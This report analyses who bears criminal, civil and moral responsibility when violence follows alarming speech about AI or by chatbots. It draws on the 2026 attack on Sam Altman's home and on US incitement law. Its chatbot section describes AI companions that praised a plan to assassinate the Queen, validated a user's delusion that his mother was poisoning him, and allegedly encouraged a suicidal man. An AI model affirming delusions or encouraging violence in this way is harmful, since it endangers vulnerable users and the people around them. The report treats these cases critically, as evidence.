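# Who Is Responsible When Violence Follows Alarming Speech About AI or by AI

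## The question of responsibility and the terms it needs

Responsibility for an act of violence rests first with the attacker. When the attacker acted after hearing or reading someone else's alarming claims, a further question is who else is responsible, and by what standard. Courts and philosophers have worked on that question for sermons, pamphlets and broadcasts. Artificial intelligence has raised it again in two settings.

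In one setting, the claims come from researchers, writers and company executives who say in public that AI may cause catastrophe or human extinction (AI-risk rhetoric). In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and investigators attributed his motive to fear that AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. In this setting, the person who might share responsibility with the attacker is the one who spoke or wrote the words. In the other setting, the claims come from a chatbot, and the candidate for shared responsibility is usually the developer, meaning the company that builds and operates the chatbot. *When The AI Says To Kill*, by the journalist Jess McHugh, reports at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which someone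 has cited conversations with a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. In both settings, the attacker alone may be responsible.

### Four judgments under one word

Much of the public argument confuses different meanings of the word "responsible". In the week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that when people put such ideas out, "they do have consequences", according to Gizmodo. The first remark criticises how people behave, while the second is a claim about cause and effect. Lehane did not accuse anyone of a crime or say that anyone owed damages, but a listener could easily think he had.

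Responsibility here covers four separate judgments. Criminal guilt means that a speaker committed an offence the law had already defined. Civil liability means that a speaker or developer must compensate someone for a harm. Causal contribution is the factual question of whether the violence would have happened without the words. Moral blame is the judgment that the speaker acted wrongly and that others may fairly resent or criticise them for it, whatever a court would decide.

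In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. He said the winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. One court found him criminally responsible for negligence, separate civil proceedings made him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. His doctors thought him responsible in the sense of sane. Two of Hart's senses, the duties that go with a role and the mental capacity to control one's actions, are considerations in reaching a verdict on someone, not verdicts themselves. A company selling a product to millions has a different role from a stranger on a forum, and a delusional attacker may lack capacity. Vincent's *A Structured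 Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* separates six concepts and traces several common disputes about responsibility to the relations between them. Four are enough for most arguments about speech and violence.

Contributing causally to violence does not always bring criminal guilt, civil liability or moral blame. For example, Ana truthfully tells her neighbour Tom that the man across the hall scratched his car. Tom, who has never hurt anyone as far as Ana knows, walks over and breaks the man's jaw. Ana contributed causally, because Tom would not have known whom to hit without her. But she committed no crime, a civil suit against her would very probably fail, and hardly anyone would blame her.

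Now suppose that Ana knows Tom once beat a man over less, and that she tells him while he is drunk because she would enjoy a scene. Her words lead to the violence in the same way as before, but she is now clearly to blame morally. A civil claim against her is at least arguable because she could foresee the violence. A prosecutor would still struggle to convict her, because she told the truth and did not urge Tom to do anything.

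Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, warns that when a person is part of the explanation of an event, people easily confuse causal responsibility with legal and moral responsibility. Arguments about AI-risk rhetoric are especially prone to this confusion. For example, "He read their warnings and then he attacked" is at most the beginning of a causal claim.

### The legal terms

The terms below come from American law because most of the disputes so far have arisen in the United States. For civil claims and causation, this section uses California's standard jury instructions because they have the clearest wording and OpenAI is based in that state.

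The **First Amendment** to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) explains that it generally protects speech outside a few narrow categories. The categories most relevant to violence are threats, speech integral to a crime (such as soliciting someone to commit it), and incitement, which is advocacy directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Advocating violence in general terms is usually protected.

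The First Amendment can also defeat a lawsuit, not only a criminal charge. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury had ordered the Westboro Baptist Church to pay millions of dollars over its picketing near a soldier's funeral, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the amendment shielded the church from that liability. This protection does not determine whether the words helped to cause an attack or whether the speaker behaved decently.

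**Criminal and civil cases.** A criminal court decides whether someone broke a statute, and the aim is punishment. A civil court decides whether one party harmed another, and the usual remedy is compensation, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*. The standard of proof is much higher in criminal cases, where jurors must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while civil jurors decide what seems most likely, according to the University of Washington School of Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks*. The same evidence can therefore justify both an acquittal in a criminal court and an award of damages in a civil one.

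**Mental state.** Most crimes require proof of what the accused intended, knew or disregarded. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the usual ladder with a drinking glass on a crowded rooftop:

- Purpose: a customer throws the glass at someone below, hoping to hit them.
- Knowledge: the customer drops it into a crowd, practically certain that it will hit somebody, though that is not the aim.
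- Recklessness: the customer leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall and hit someone.
- Negligence: the customer leaves it on the ledge without noticing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

Reckless and negligent customers do the same thing with the glass and may cause the same injury. They differ in their state of mind, which is why private messages, earlier complaints and internal warnings are such important evidence in real disputes.

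The ladder comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, an influential template that federal courts sometimes consult, although federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of its own. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. The word "unjustifiable" is important when the speech is a warning. Someone who shouts that a building is on fire knows that people may get hurt in the rush for the door, but is not reckless if there is good reason to think the building is burning. The assessment under the Code includes the purpose of the conduct, so a speaker's reasons for raising an alarm count as well as the chance that some listener will react badly.

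**Duty of care.** Negligence is also a civil claim, with a lower standard that doesn't require a gross departure from reasonable care. Courts mostly ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances. But the plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a legal duty to take care, then that the defendant breached it and the breach caused the harm. The judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty exists.

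In California, the basic rule is that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Under the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), however, a defendant generally has no duty to protect one person from another's conduct without a special relationship to one of them, such as a college has with its students. A defendant who put the victim in peril cannot invoke the rule that people have no duty to rescue strangers. Much of the argument about chatbots is over whether the chatbot's output created the danger or the developer merely failed to stop a user who was already dangerous. The developer's position is much weaker in the first case.

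Ana's remark was a **but-for cause** because Tom would not have hit that man without it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), civil jurors look for a "substantial factor", which must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff has to show that the conduct more likely than not caused the harm.

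It is hard to show that published words were a but-for cause of violence, meaning that the violence would not have happened without them. Suppose an attacker had read forty similar warnings about AI. If any one of them had been missing, he would probably have done the same thing, so no single warning is a but-for cause, even if the forty together moved him. However, California courts do not apply the but-for test when several causes were each enough to bring about the harm, and a 2017 appeals court ruling in a tobacco case extended this exception to causes that were enough only when combined with some of the others. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a smaller group of the forty, including the defendant's warning, would have been enough to move the attacker, but would still have to show that the defendant's warning made more than a negligible or theoretical contribution. For crimes that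 require a resulting injury, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2025) adds that the injury must be the direct, natural and probable consequence of the act, meaning one that a reasonable person would expect if nothing unusual intervened.

A **superseding cause** is a later act, often a free and deliberate crime, that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts need rules like this to limit liability because, as the California Supreme Court observed in 2015, the causes of an event "may be traced back to the dawn of humanity". Tom's parents, for example, are but-for causes of the broken jaw, and so is whoever sold him the car.

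An attacker's free choice does not always clear everyone who came before, though people often state the rule as if it did. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant has to prove that a third person's crime came after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. Ana could probably prove both in the first version of the story but not in the second.

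The defence also does not fit every kind of claim. In 2013 a California appeals court held that the trial court should not have given jurors this instruction in a suit over the design of a truck's windshield. Someone had thrown concrete at the truck, and its driver died. The thrower had not taken advantage of any defect in the glass. The ruling could help plaintiffs who argue that a chatbot is a defective product.

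### Four cases for comparison

The facts of real incidents are disputed, and people tend to judge them by what they already think of AI companies or their critics. This report therefore compares four invented cases, described below, and each later section includes a verdict on them. In every case, someone who saw the words later commits or attempts serious violence.

In Case A, a writer says that AI will probably kill everyone, asks states to ban its development and enforce the ban, and condemns private violence.

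Case B: An anonymous forum user writes that AI executives deserve to be killed. The post names no time and sets out no plan.

Case C: A chatbot tells a delusional user that a relative is plotting to kill him. It adds that he must act tonight.

Case D: A chatbot gives neutral, factual answers to a series of questions. An attacker later uses the answers.

The writer in Case A makes the most frightening claim in the four cases but rejects the violence that follows, while the forum user in Case B predicts nothing and approves of killing. A standard that treats the two alike is probably based on how alarming speech is, when it should be based on how much the speech encourages violence. Cases C and D involve the same technology but different outputs, so comparing them helps separate objections to a particular output from objections to chatbots in general.

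### The order of the inquiry

An assessor should settle the facts before applying any label: the exact words, their date and audience, whether they reached the attacker, and what else was influencing that person. After the attack on Altman's home, people began assigning blame before the facts were known. On April 14, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that acknowledged much about the incident was still unknown and described an already heated dispute over who was to blame for the apocalyptic tone of the debate. Two days later, Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that some people online had blamed the attacks on "AI doomers".

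Tognazzini points out that showing a person was not causally responsible for an outcome may also clear them legally and morally. If the attacker never encountered the writer's essay, even at second hand, nobody can fairly hold the writer responsible for the attack. The writer could still be responsible for the words themselves, because solicitation and threats can be crimes even if no violence follows.

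The criminal tests come next because they have the most precise elements and the highest standard of proof. Chatbots complicate these tests because it is unclear whose mental state a court should examine, and an assessor has to resolve that before going further with Case C or Case D. Civil claims follow, with looser standards of fault and proof. Claims about whole populations come after those, and moral blame comes last. The population claims include "stochastic terrorism", the contested idea that mass hostile rhetoric makes violence by some unknown person statistically more likely.

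The narrow tests come first because a speaker who meets one will usually meet the broader ones too. Someone who deliberately urged a crowd to commit an immediate killing, and succeeded, will almost certainly be blameworthy and very likely liable in damages. Meeting a broad test doesn't establish that a narrow one is met, since people can speak carelessly or cruelly without committing any offence. Starting with a broad label can also bias the analysis. "Dangerous rhetoric" is easily applied to both Case A and Case B, and someone who has applied it will be inclined to read the evidence about intent, audience and timing in ways that support it.

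## Establishing what was said and what reached the attacker

An assessor first needs the exact words and their context, because a paraphrase such as "they told him AI had to be stopped" could describe a petition or an order to kill. The assessor then needs the date and the audience. A post written after the attack can't have influenced it, and a remark to one angry acquaintance carries a different risk from the same remark in a book.

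The assessor needs proof that the attacker saw or heard the words. Good evidence includes a reply by the attacker in the same thread, a quotation in the attacker's own writing, or a statement before the attack that names the source. A statement after arrest is weaker because a defendant may gain by blaming someone else. Membership in the speaker's online forum is weaker still, since most members of a large forum never see most of its posts.

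The last step is to look for other influences on the attacker and for signs that he wanted violence before he encountered the speech. This depends mostly on dates. If a man buys a weapon in March and first reads an alarming essay in April, the essay may have hardened his resolve, but it did not give him the idea. If he read the essay first, it may have influenced him, though the order of events alone does not prove it.

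Exposure is easy to prove when the speech came from a chatbot, because the user is the only audience and the log records every reply. But the developer, the police or a grieving family holds the log, and the public usually sees only excerpts that one of them chose. Proving what the developer knew requires separate evidence, because a model can process a message that no employee ever reads.

### The attack of April 10, 2026

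The main document on the attack on Sam Altman's home is an affidavit by an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. By her account, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring San Francisco houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m., and the top of a driveway gate caught fire. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. (The Associated Press report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, puts less than an hour between the two events. The affidavit's times are 83 minutes apart. Early accounts of any attack contain slips like this.)

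Police found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. The first part, "Your Last Warning", carried his name. In it he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes" he had to lead by example. He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas the same day.

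If the document is Moreno-Gama's, it is strong evidence of his aim and his stated reason for it, but much weaker evidence of who persuaded him. In the lines that Villalobos quotes, Moreno-Gama credits no author, book or group for his views. He also urges killing and names targets, so he is a speaker himself, and his words are far closer to criminal speech than any warning about AI that he is known to have read.

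A complaint of this kind is not a finding, though people often treat it as one. Villalobos states that she included only the facts needed to show probable cause, the modest standard for an arrest. The press release that accompanied the charges, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), adds a claim that Villalobos does not make, that Moreno-Gama "requested others to join his movement". The document may well contain such a request, but anyone who repeats the claim is relying on a prosecutor's summary of a text they have not seen. The same release ends with the reminder that a complaint "merely alleges" crimes.

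Even the names of the charges can mislead. One federal count is possession of an unregistered firearm, which readers may take to mean a gun. The count relies on the federal definition of "firearm," which includes incendiary bombs. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a hotel housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to Moreno-Gama two days after the attack, but the count does not concern that gun.

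The other federal count, attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, carries five to twenty years in prison. In the state case, San Francisco's district attorney charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, among other offences, as reported in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, according to the Associated Press (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

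On July 8 the judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack and that the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. As of the July 8 hearing, no court had decided whether he meant to kill anyone or how far illness explains what he did.

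Police also had not settled whether he acted alone. Maxwell, drawing on records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained, reports that investigators wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a companion who urged him on would matter more to the question of shared responsibility than any book he owned.

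### What reached him, and when he turned to violence

This case has better evidence of exposure than most because Longview Investigations, a team of reporters making a podcast about AI, interviewed Moreno-Gama in late January 2026, more than two months before the attack. He told them that "what really got me into it" was the arguments of people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, three prominent advocates of the view that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He had found their arguments sensible and the replies to them mostly poor. He faced no charges at the time and had nothing obvious to gain by naming them, so it is fair to treat his exposure to their arguments as established.

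That shows where his fear came from, but not why he was interested in killing. On that subject he mentioned Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. He had told one of the reporters in a private message that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". In the interview he said that he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that so many people could excuse it. When the interviewer asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much of a dent.

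His interest in violence therefore goes back to January at the latest. Moreno-Gama had talked of attacking technology executives months before The New Yorker published its long investigation of Altman, so the article, often suggested as the trigger, could not have started that interest. It appeared a few days before the attack, as Lozano and Oyekanmi note, and could at most have affected his timing or his choice of target. No public evidence shows that he read it.

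His forum posts have drawn more attention than the interview. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. According to the group, none explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. The group also says he attended no events and joined no campaigns.

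PauseAI does not quote the ambiguous message. It may be the post of December 3, 2025, which *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes as "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The gaming site Attack of the Fanboy reports that a moderator replied immediately, warning that advocating violence would result in an instant ban. The moderator had only that sentence to judge by, and in December "act" could as easily have meant joining a march, even though it looks sinister after the attack.

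A second group, Stop AI, which favours civil disobedience, gave him a similar answer. It told Goldman's readers in a public post that he had joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He received a firm yes and stopped posting. The exchange is evidence against the claim that the group encouraged him, and it also shows that he was thinking about violence when he arrived or very soon after.

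Both critics and defenders of these groups have quoted selectively. Garry Tan, an investor who argues that the ideology produced the attack, writes in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* that Moreno-Gama was a PauseAI member who held "six community roles". PauseAI says he had no role. Both statements may be literally true, because a "role" on Discord is a label attached to an account, and many servers let users pick their own. A reader who saw only Tan's version would imagine an organiser, while PauseAI's version omits the labels. Tan also writes that PauseAI deleted the messages after the attack. PauseAI says that a moderator began removing them as part of a routine ban, and that it stopped the removal because investigators might need them. The complete server records would settle both points.

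Tan treats Yudkowsky's words in the same way. He quotes a sentence from Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time, which describes everyone dying as the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI in current conditions. Tan then adds, "Not probably. Not maybe. Everyone", although "most likely" does mean probably. He also writes that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". Yudkowsky proposed that governments be willing to use force to uphold an international agreement. A reader may find that proposal alarming or wrong, but it was addressed to states, and leaving that out makes it sound much closer to a call for private attacks.

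Some leads in Tan's article are still worth following. Tan reports that Moreno-Gama recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, about four months before the attack, and that in January he published an essay calling extinction "nearly certain". If the posts are authentic, they confirm what Moreno-Gama told Longview about his reading.

The fear of extinction was also voiced within the AI industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that in a 2015 post, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It is unknown whether Moreno-Gama ever read that post, so it cannot count as a cause of what he did. The same standard applies to every other speaker, so an assessor who counts Yudkowsky's general influence without proof of a particular text would have to count Altman's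 too. In Yudkowsky's case, the proof of exposure is Moreno-Gama's own statement.

His mental state is the hardest influence to assess. Ward has said that he is autistic and was in a mental health crisis. The Longview interviewer found him "earnest" and "cogent" in January. They may both be right, because psychosis can develop within weeks, and an hour's conversation in January reveals little about his state in April. If his lawyers prove psychosis, the question will be whether the extinction arguments shaped the delusion or only supplied its subject, and the public evidence so far isn't enough to tell.

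### Blame before motive

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz shared an early news report that described the house as the apparent target of a second attack. Police arrested two people. Nolan noted in Fortune that by April 16 it was still unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman. Dee reports in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* that OpenAI denied a connection, but points out that a company in its position might have done so even if there was one. The incident should be left out of any count of attacks motivated by fear of AI until someone establishes a motive.

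The Indianapolis shooting offers at least a clue to motive. According to Tan, an attacker fired 13 rounds into the front door of city councillor Ron Gibson's home on April 6, while Gibson's eight-year-old son was inside, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Tan presents this attack and the one on Altman's home as the endpoint of a single ideology about human extinction, but the note does not mention extinction. Nolan describes widespread local opposition that blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects in one three-month period of 2025, driven by concerns about electricity bills, water use, and dust and light pollution from construction. Someone with those concerns could have written the note without having heard of Yudkowsky.

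Sam Kirchner's case is different because he was an insider, a co-founder of Stop AI. In November 2025 callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and the company told staff to shelter in place. Goldman reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. People who had been in touch with him until the previous evening published a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, saying they feared he might be a danger to himself or others but knew of no specific threat. They had also warned the major AI companies' security teams. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

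The public has second-hand reports of a threat, a denial of any knowledge of one, and no attack. Kirchner's background justifies a narrower claim, that someone deeply involved in the movement may have moved towards violence. Colleagues who shared his fears about AI raised the alarm about him. Tan mentions that Kirchner may have bought weapons, while the people who issued the statement had not believed that he owned one or could get one, and neither side knew for certain.

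Some of the people assigning blame may not be who they seem. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an exposé of Acutus, a news site that quickly condemned the group after the firebombing and reportedly published under the name of a journalist who does not exist. PauseAI has an obvious interest in the story. Ten articles may all rest on one anonymous post, so each claim about a suspect should be traced to a document or a witness.

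### What the chatbot records contain

The oldest of the chatbot cases has the most reliable record, because a court has examined it. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he called Sarai on Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or partners. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied that it was "impressed". When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Prosecutors read these messages out in court, and nobody disputes them.

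Chail's plan predated the chatbot's replies, which limits how much they can explain. He joined Replika in early December 2021, but earlier that year he had applied for posts in the armed forces in the hope of getting close to the royal family. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. The judge who sentenced him to nine years in 2023 concluded that he had formed homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. The replies encouraged his plan and may have helped sustain it, which would still be a contribution. There is no public account of anyone at Luka, the company behind Replika, reading the messages before his arrest.

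Stein-Erik Soelberg's case comes closest to Case C. In August 2025 Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot assured him he was not crazy. When he described his mother's anger over a printer he had switched off, it replied that her reaction fitted that of someone protecting a surveillance device. When he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him, it told him it believed him.

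Soelberg chose which of those replies to publish. The chats he posted contain no discussion of killing his mother, and they include a suggestion that he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. His mother's estate, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company has refused to hand over the complete logs. It would be wrong to assume the worst about the missing chats, or to assume that they were harmless. The public record does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the conversations before the killing.

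Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini. He had attacked nobody. Most of what is known about the conversations comes from his father's lawsuit, which alleges that Gemini posed as Gavalas's sentient wife, persuaded him that federal agents were watching him and sent him, armed, to a site near Miami's airport to destroy a vehicle that never came. The complaint quotes Gemini as telling him, "You are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive."

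Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. This is compatible with the family's account, because a log of several weeks can contain both hotline numbers and the passages that the family quotes, and each side has reason to present its own part. The important question is whether the chatbot dropped the story after giving the hotline number or went straight back to it. The family also alleges that the company's safeguards failed to bring in a human being. That allegation concerns what Google should have noticed, and it does not establish that any employee had read the chats.

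In the other two cases the attackers killed strangers, and the arguments turn on what the companies knew.

A shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with it, had used ChatGPT extensively, and the released messages include questions about firearms, the campus and public reactions to shootings. Florida's attorney general, who has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, describes ChatGPT's replies as advice to a killer. OpenAI says they were factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage violence.

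To choose between these descriptions, an assessor has to read the questions in order. A factual answer about a building's busiest hours is innocent when the user appears to want a quiet place to study, but much less so if he has just written that he wants to hurt people. OpenAI's knowledge is also in dispute. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her claim on the ground that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both claims are litigants' arguments. OpenAI says that after the shooting it identified an account believed to be the shooter's and passed the information to police.

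OpenAI can't fully make the same argument about Tumbler Ridge. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the small British Columbia town, two at home and six at a school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert Canadian police, and some wanted to. The company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and contacted police only after the killings.

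This is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew of a worrying user, but not that they knew of a plan to attack the school. Hindsight makes the two easy to confuse. Police also had some warning. They had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner.

The model's side of these conversations is harder to judge. OpenAI has cited more than 1,800 refusals and 500 referrals to help. These numbers matter because a chatbot that keeps refusing is not obviously urging anyone on. But they are the company's own, and they leave out the replies that were not refusals, even though one harmful answer could matter more than a thousand refusals. A high count is also awkward for the company, because if the refusals concerned violence, each was another sign that something was wrong with the user. The assessor would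 need to know what triggered the refusals and how many came before the ban.

### The record in the four cases

In Case A, an assessor should record both the writer's prediction that AI will probably kill everyone and the writer's condemnation of private violence. The assessor would then have to show that the attacker had encountered the essay or its argument, and ask whether he already wanted to attack someone. Moreno-Gama's interview would show that he had encountered Yudkowsky's arguments, but not that he had encountered any particular essay.

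The forum post in Case B is short, so there is less to quote out of context, but it is harder to prove that the attacker saw it. Server logs might show that he opened the thread. Without a log, a reply or a saved copy, one post among thousands is only a possible influence. The anonymous author might also be the attacker, in which case the post is evidence of his intent and there is no other speaker to blame.

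In Case C, the log proves both what the chatbot said and that the user saw it. An assessor still has to establish whether the user had decided to kill before the chatbot told him to act that night, and whether anyone at the developer had seen the conversation. In Case D, the most important evidence is the user's half of the log. If he never revealed a violent purpose, the answers are as neutral in the full record as in the excerpt. If he did, the facts no longer match Case D, and an assessor should not apply its verdict to them.

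## Applying the American incitement test

In the United States, the First Amendment limits when a speaker can be held legally responsible for someone else's violence. One way to overcome that protection is to show that the words were incitement. The constitutional standard for incitement is the same in criminal and civil cases, so civil suits provide some of the best examples of how judges apply it.

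### From "clear and present danger" to *Brandenburg*

The US Supreme Court started with a much looser rule. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a case about pamphlets urging resistance to the military draft, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. The Court upheld the conviction, even though the phrase sounds strict. In the same term, it upheld the conviction of the socialist politician Eugene Debs for speaking against the war.

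Dissenting later that year, Holmes argued for a tighter rule, under which Congress could limit the expression of opinion only where there was "present danger of immediate evil or an intent to bring it about". The majority did not adopt it. In 1927 the Court upheld a California law against advocating violent political change, and in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) it upheld convictions for what prosecutors called a conspiracy to teach Marxist doctrine. Under the *Dennis* formula, judges were to weigh the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the invasion of free speech.

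Under that formula, a large enough harm makes up for a small probability. A judge applying it to warnings about AI could reason that the murder of a chief executive is grave enough to justify silencing an author, even if hardly any reader would attempt it. (Many people who worry about extinction from AI use the same arithmetic.)

The current rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. The leader said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of violence as a means of political reform. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced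 him to one to ten years in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled its 1927 decision. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only where it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. The Court struck down the Ohio law because the law did not distinguish advocacy from incitement. It did not apply each element of the new test to the Klan leader's speech, so courts had to work out in later cases what the elements mean.

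### Encouragement and intent

The phrase "directed to" covers both the words and the speaker's state of mind.

The words have to encourage a crime, openly or by implication. A prediction does not do that, even a terrifying one, and neither does an argument that violence is morally right. In *Brandenburg* the Court repeated an earlier statement that teaching the "moral propriety or even moral necessity" of violence differs from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". A lecturer who defends the assassination of tyrants is therefore protected. A blogger who extends the argument to AI executives is probably protected too, as long as he is defending a thesis and not preparing anyone to act on it.

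The speaker also has to intend the crime. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats, the Supreme Court said incitement requires specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". That covers the rooftop customers who throw or drop the glass, but not the one who leaves it on the ledge knowing it might fall. In *Lee v. Trump* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed that a speaker who merely ignores "a known substantial risk" of violence has not committed incitement.

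Most accusations against people who warn about AI fail the intent requirement. Critics usually accuse them of publishing their warnings despite knowing that some unstable person might take the warnings too seriously. Even if that is true, it is recklessness at most, not intent.

### Imminence

The leading case on imminence is the US Supreme Court's *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police arrested Hess at an antiwar demonstration on a college campus for loudly saying, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". The Indiana courts found that he had intended to incite the crowd to further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction. It said his words were at best counsel for "present moderation", since "later" implies "not now", and at worst "advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time".

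*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) grew out of a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi in the 1960s. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer discuss the case in an episode of their podcast recorded days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, posted watchers outside the shops to write down the names of black residents who broke the boycott. Organisers circulated the names and read them aloud at meetings in churches. Some of the people named suffered violent attacks, and someone fired shots into a home. Charles Evers, who helped lead the boycott, had warned that boycott breakers would have their necks broken.

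The shop owners won a verdict against the organisers, and the Supreme Court overturned it. With one possible exception, the violence of 1966 came weeks or months after the speech Evers gave that April, and the trial judge had found no violence after a second speech in 1969. The Court said that it would have faced a substantial question if violence had followed Evers's words. (It also limited the damages that shop owners can recover when only part of a boycott is violent, which matters more for civil claims.)

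The decision in *Hess* depended on the time the speaker named, and *Claiborne* shows that the time that actually passes also matters. The Court has never set a limit in hours or days, but an attack three years after an essay is far outside anything it has treated as imminent.

Urgent language alone does not satisfy this element. Moreno-Gama's December 2025 post, "it's time to actually act", is urgent but identifies no unlawful act.

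### Likelihood

Finally, the speech must be likely to produce the imminent lawless action. Violence afterwards does not prove that it was likely beforehand, and a violent reaction does not turn lawful words into incitement. In 2015 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in favour of Christian evangelists who had insulted Islam before a crowd of Muslims at a festival in Michigan. The crowd's violence was predictable, but the speakers had not encouraged it.

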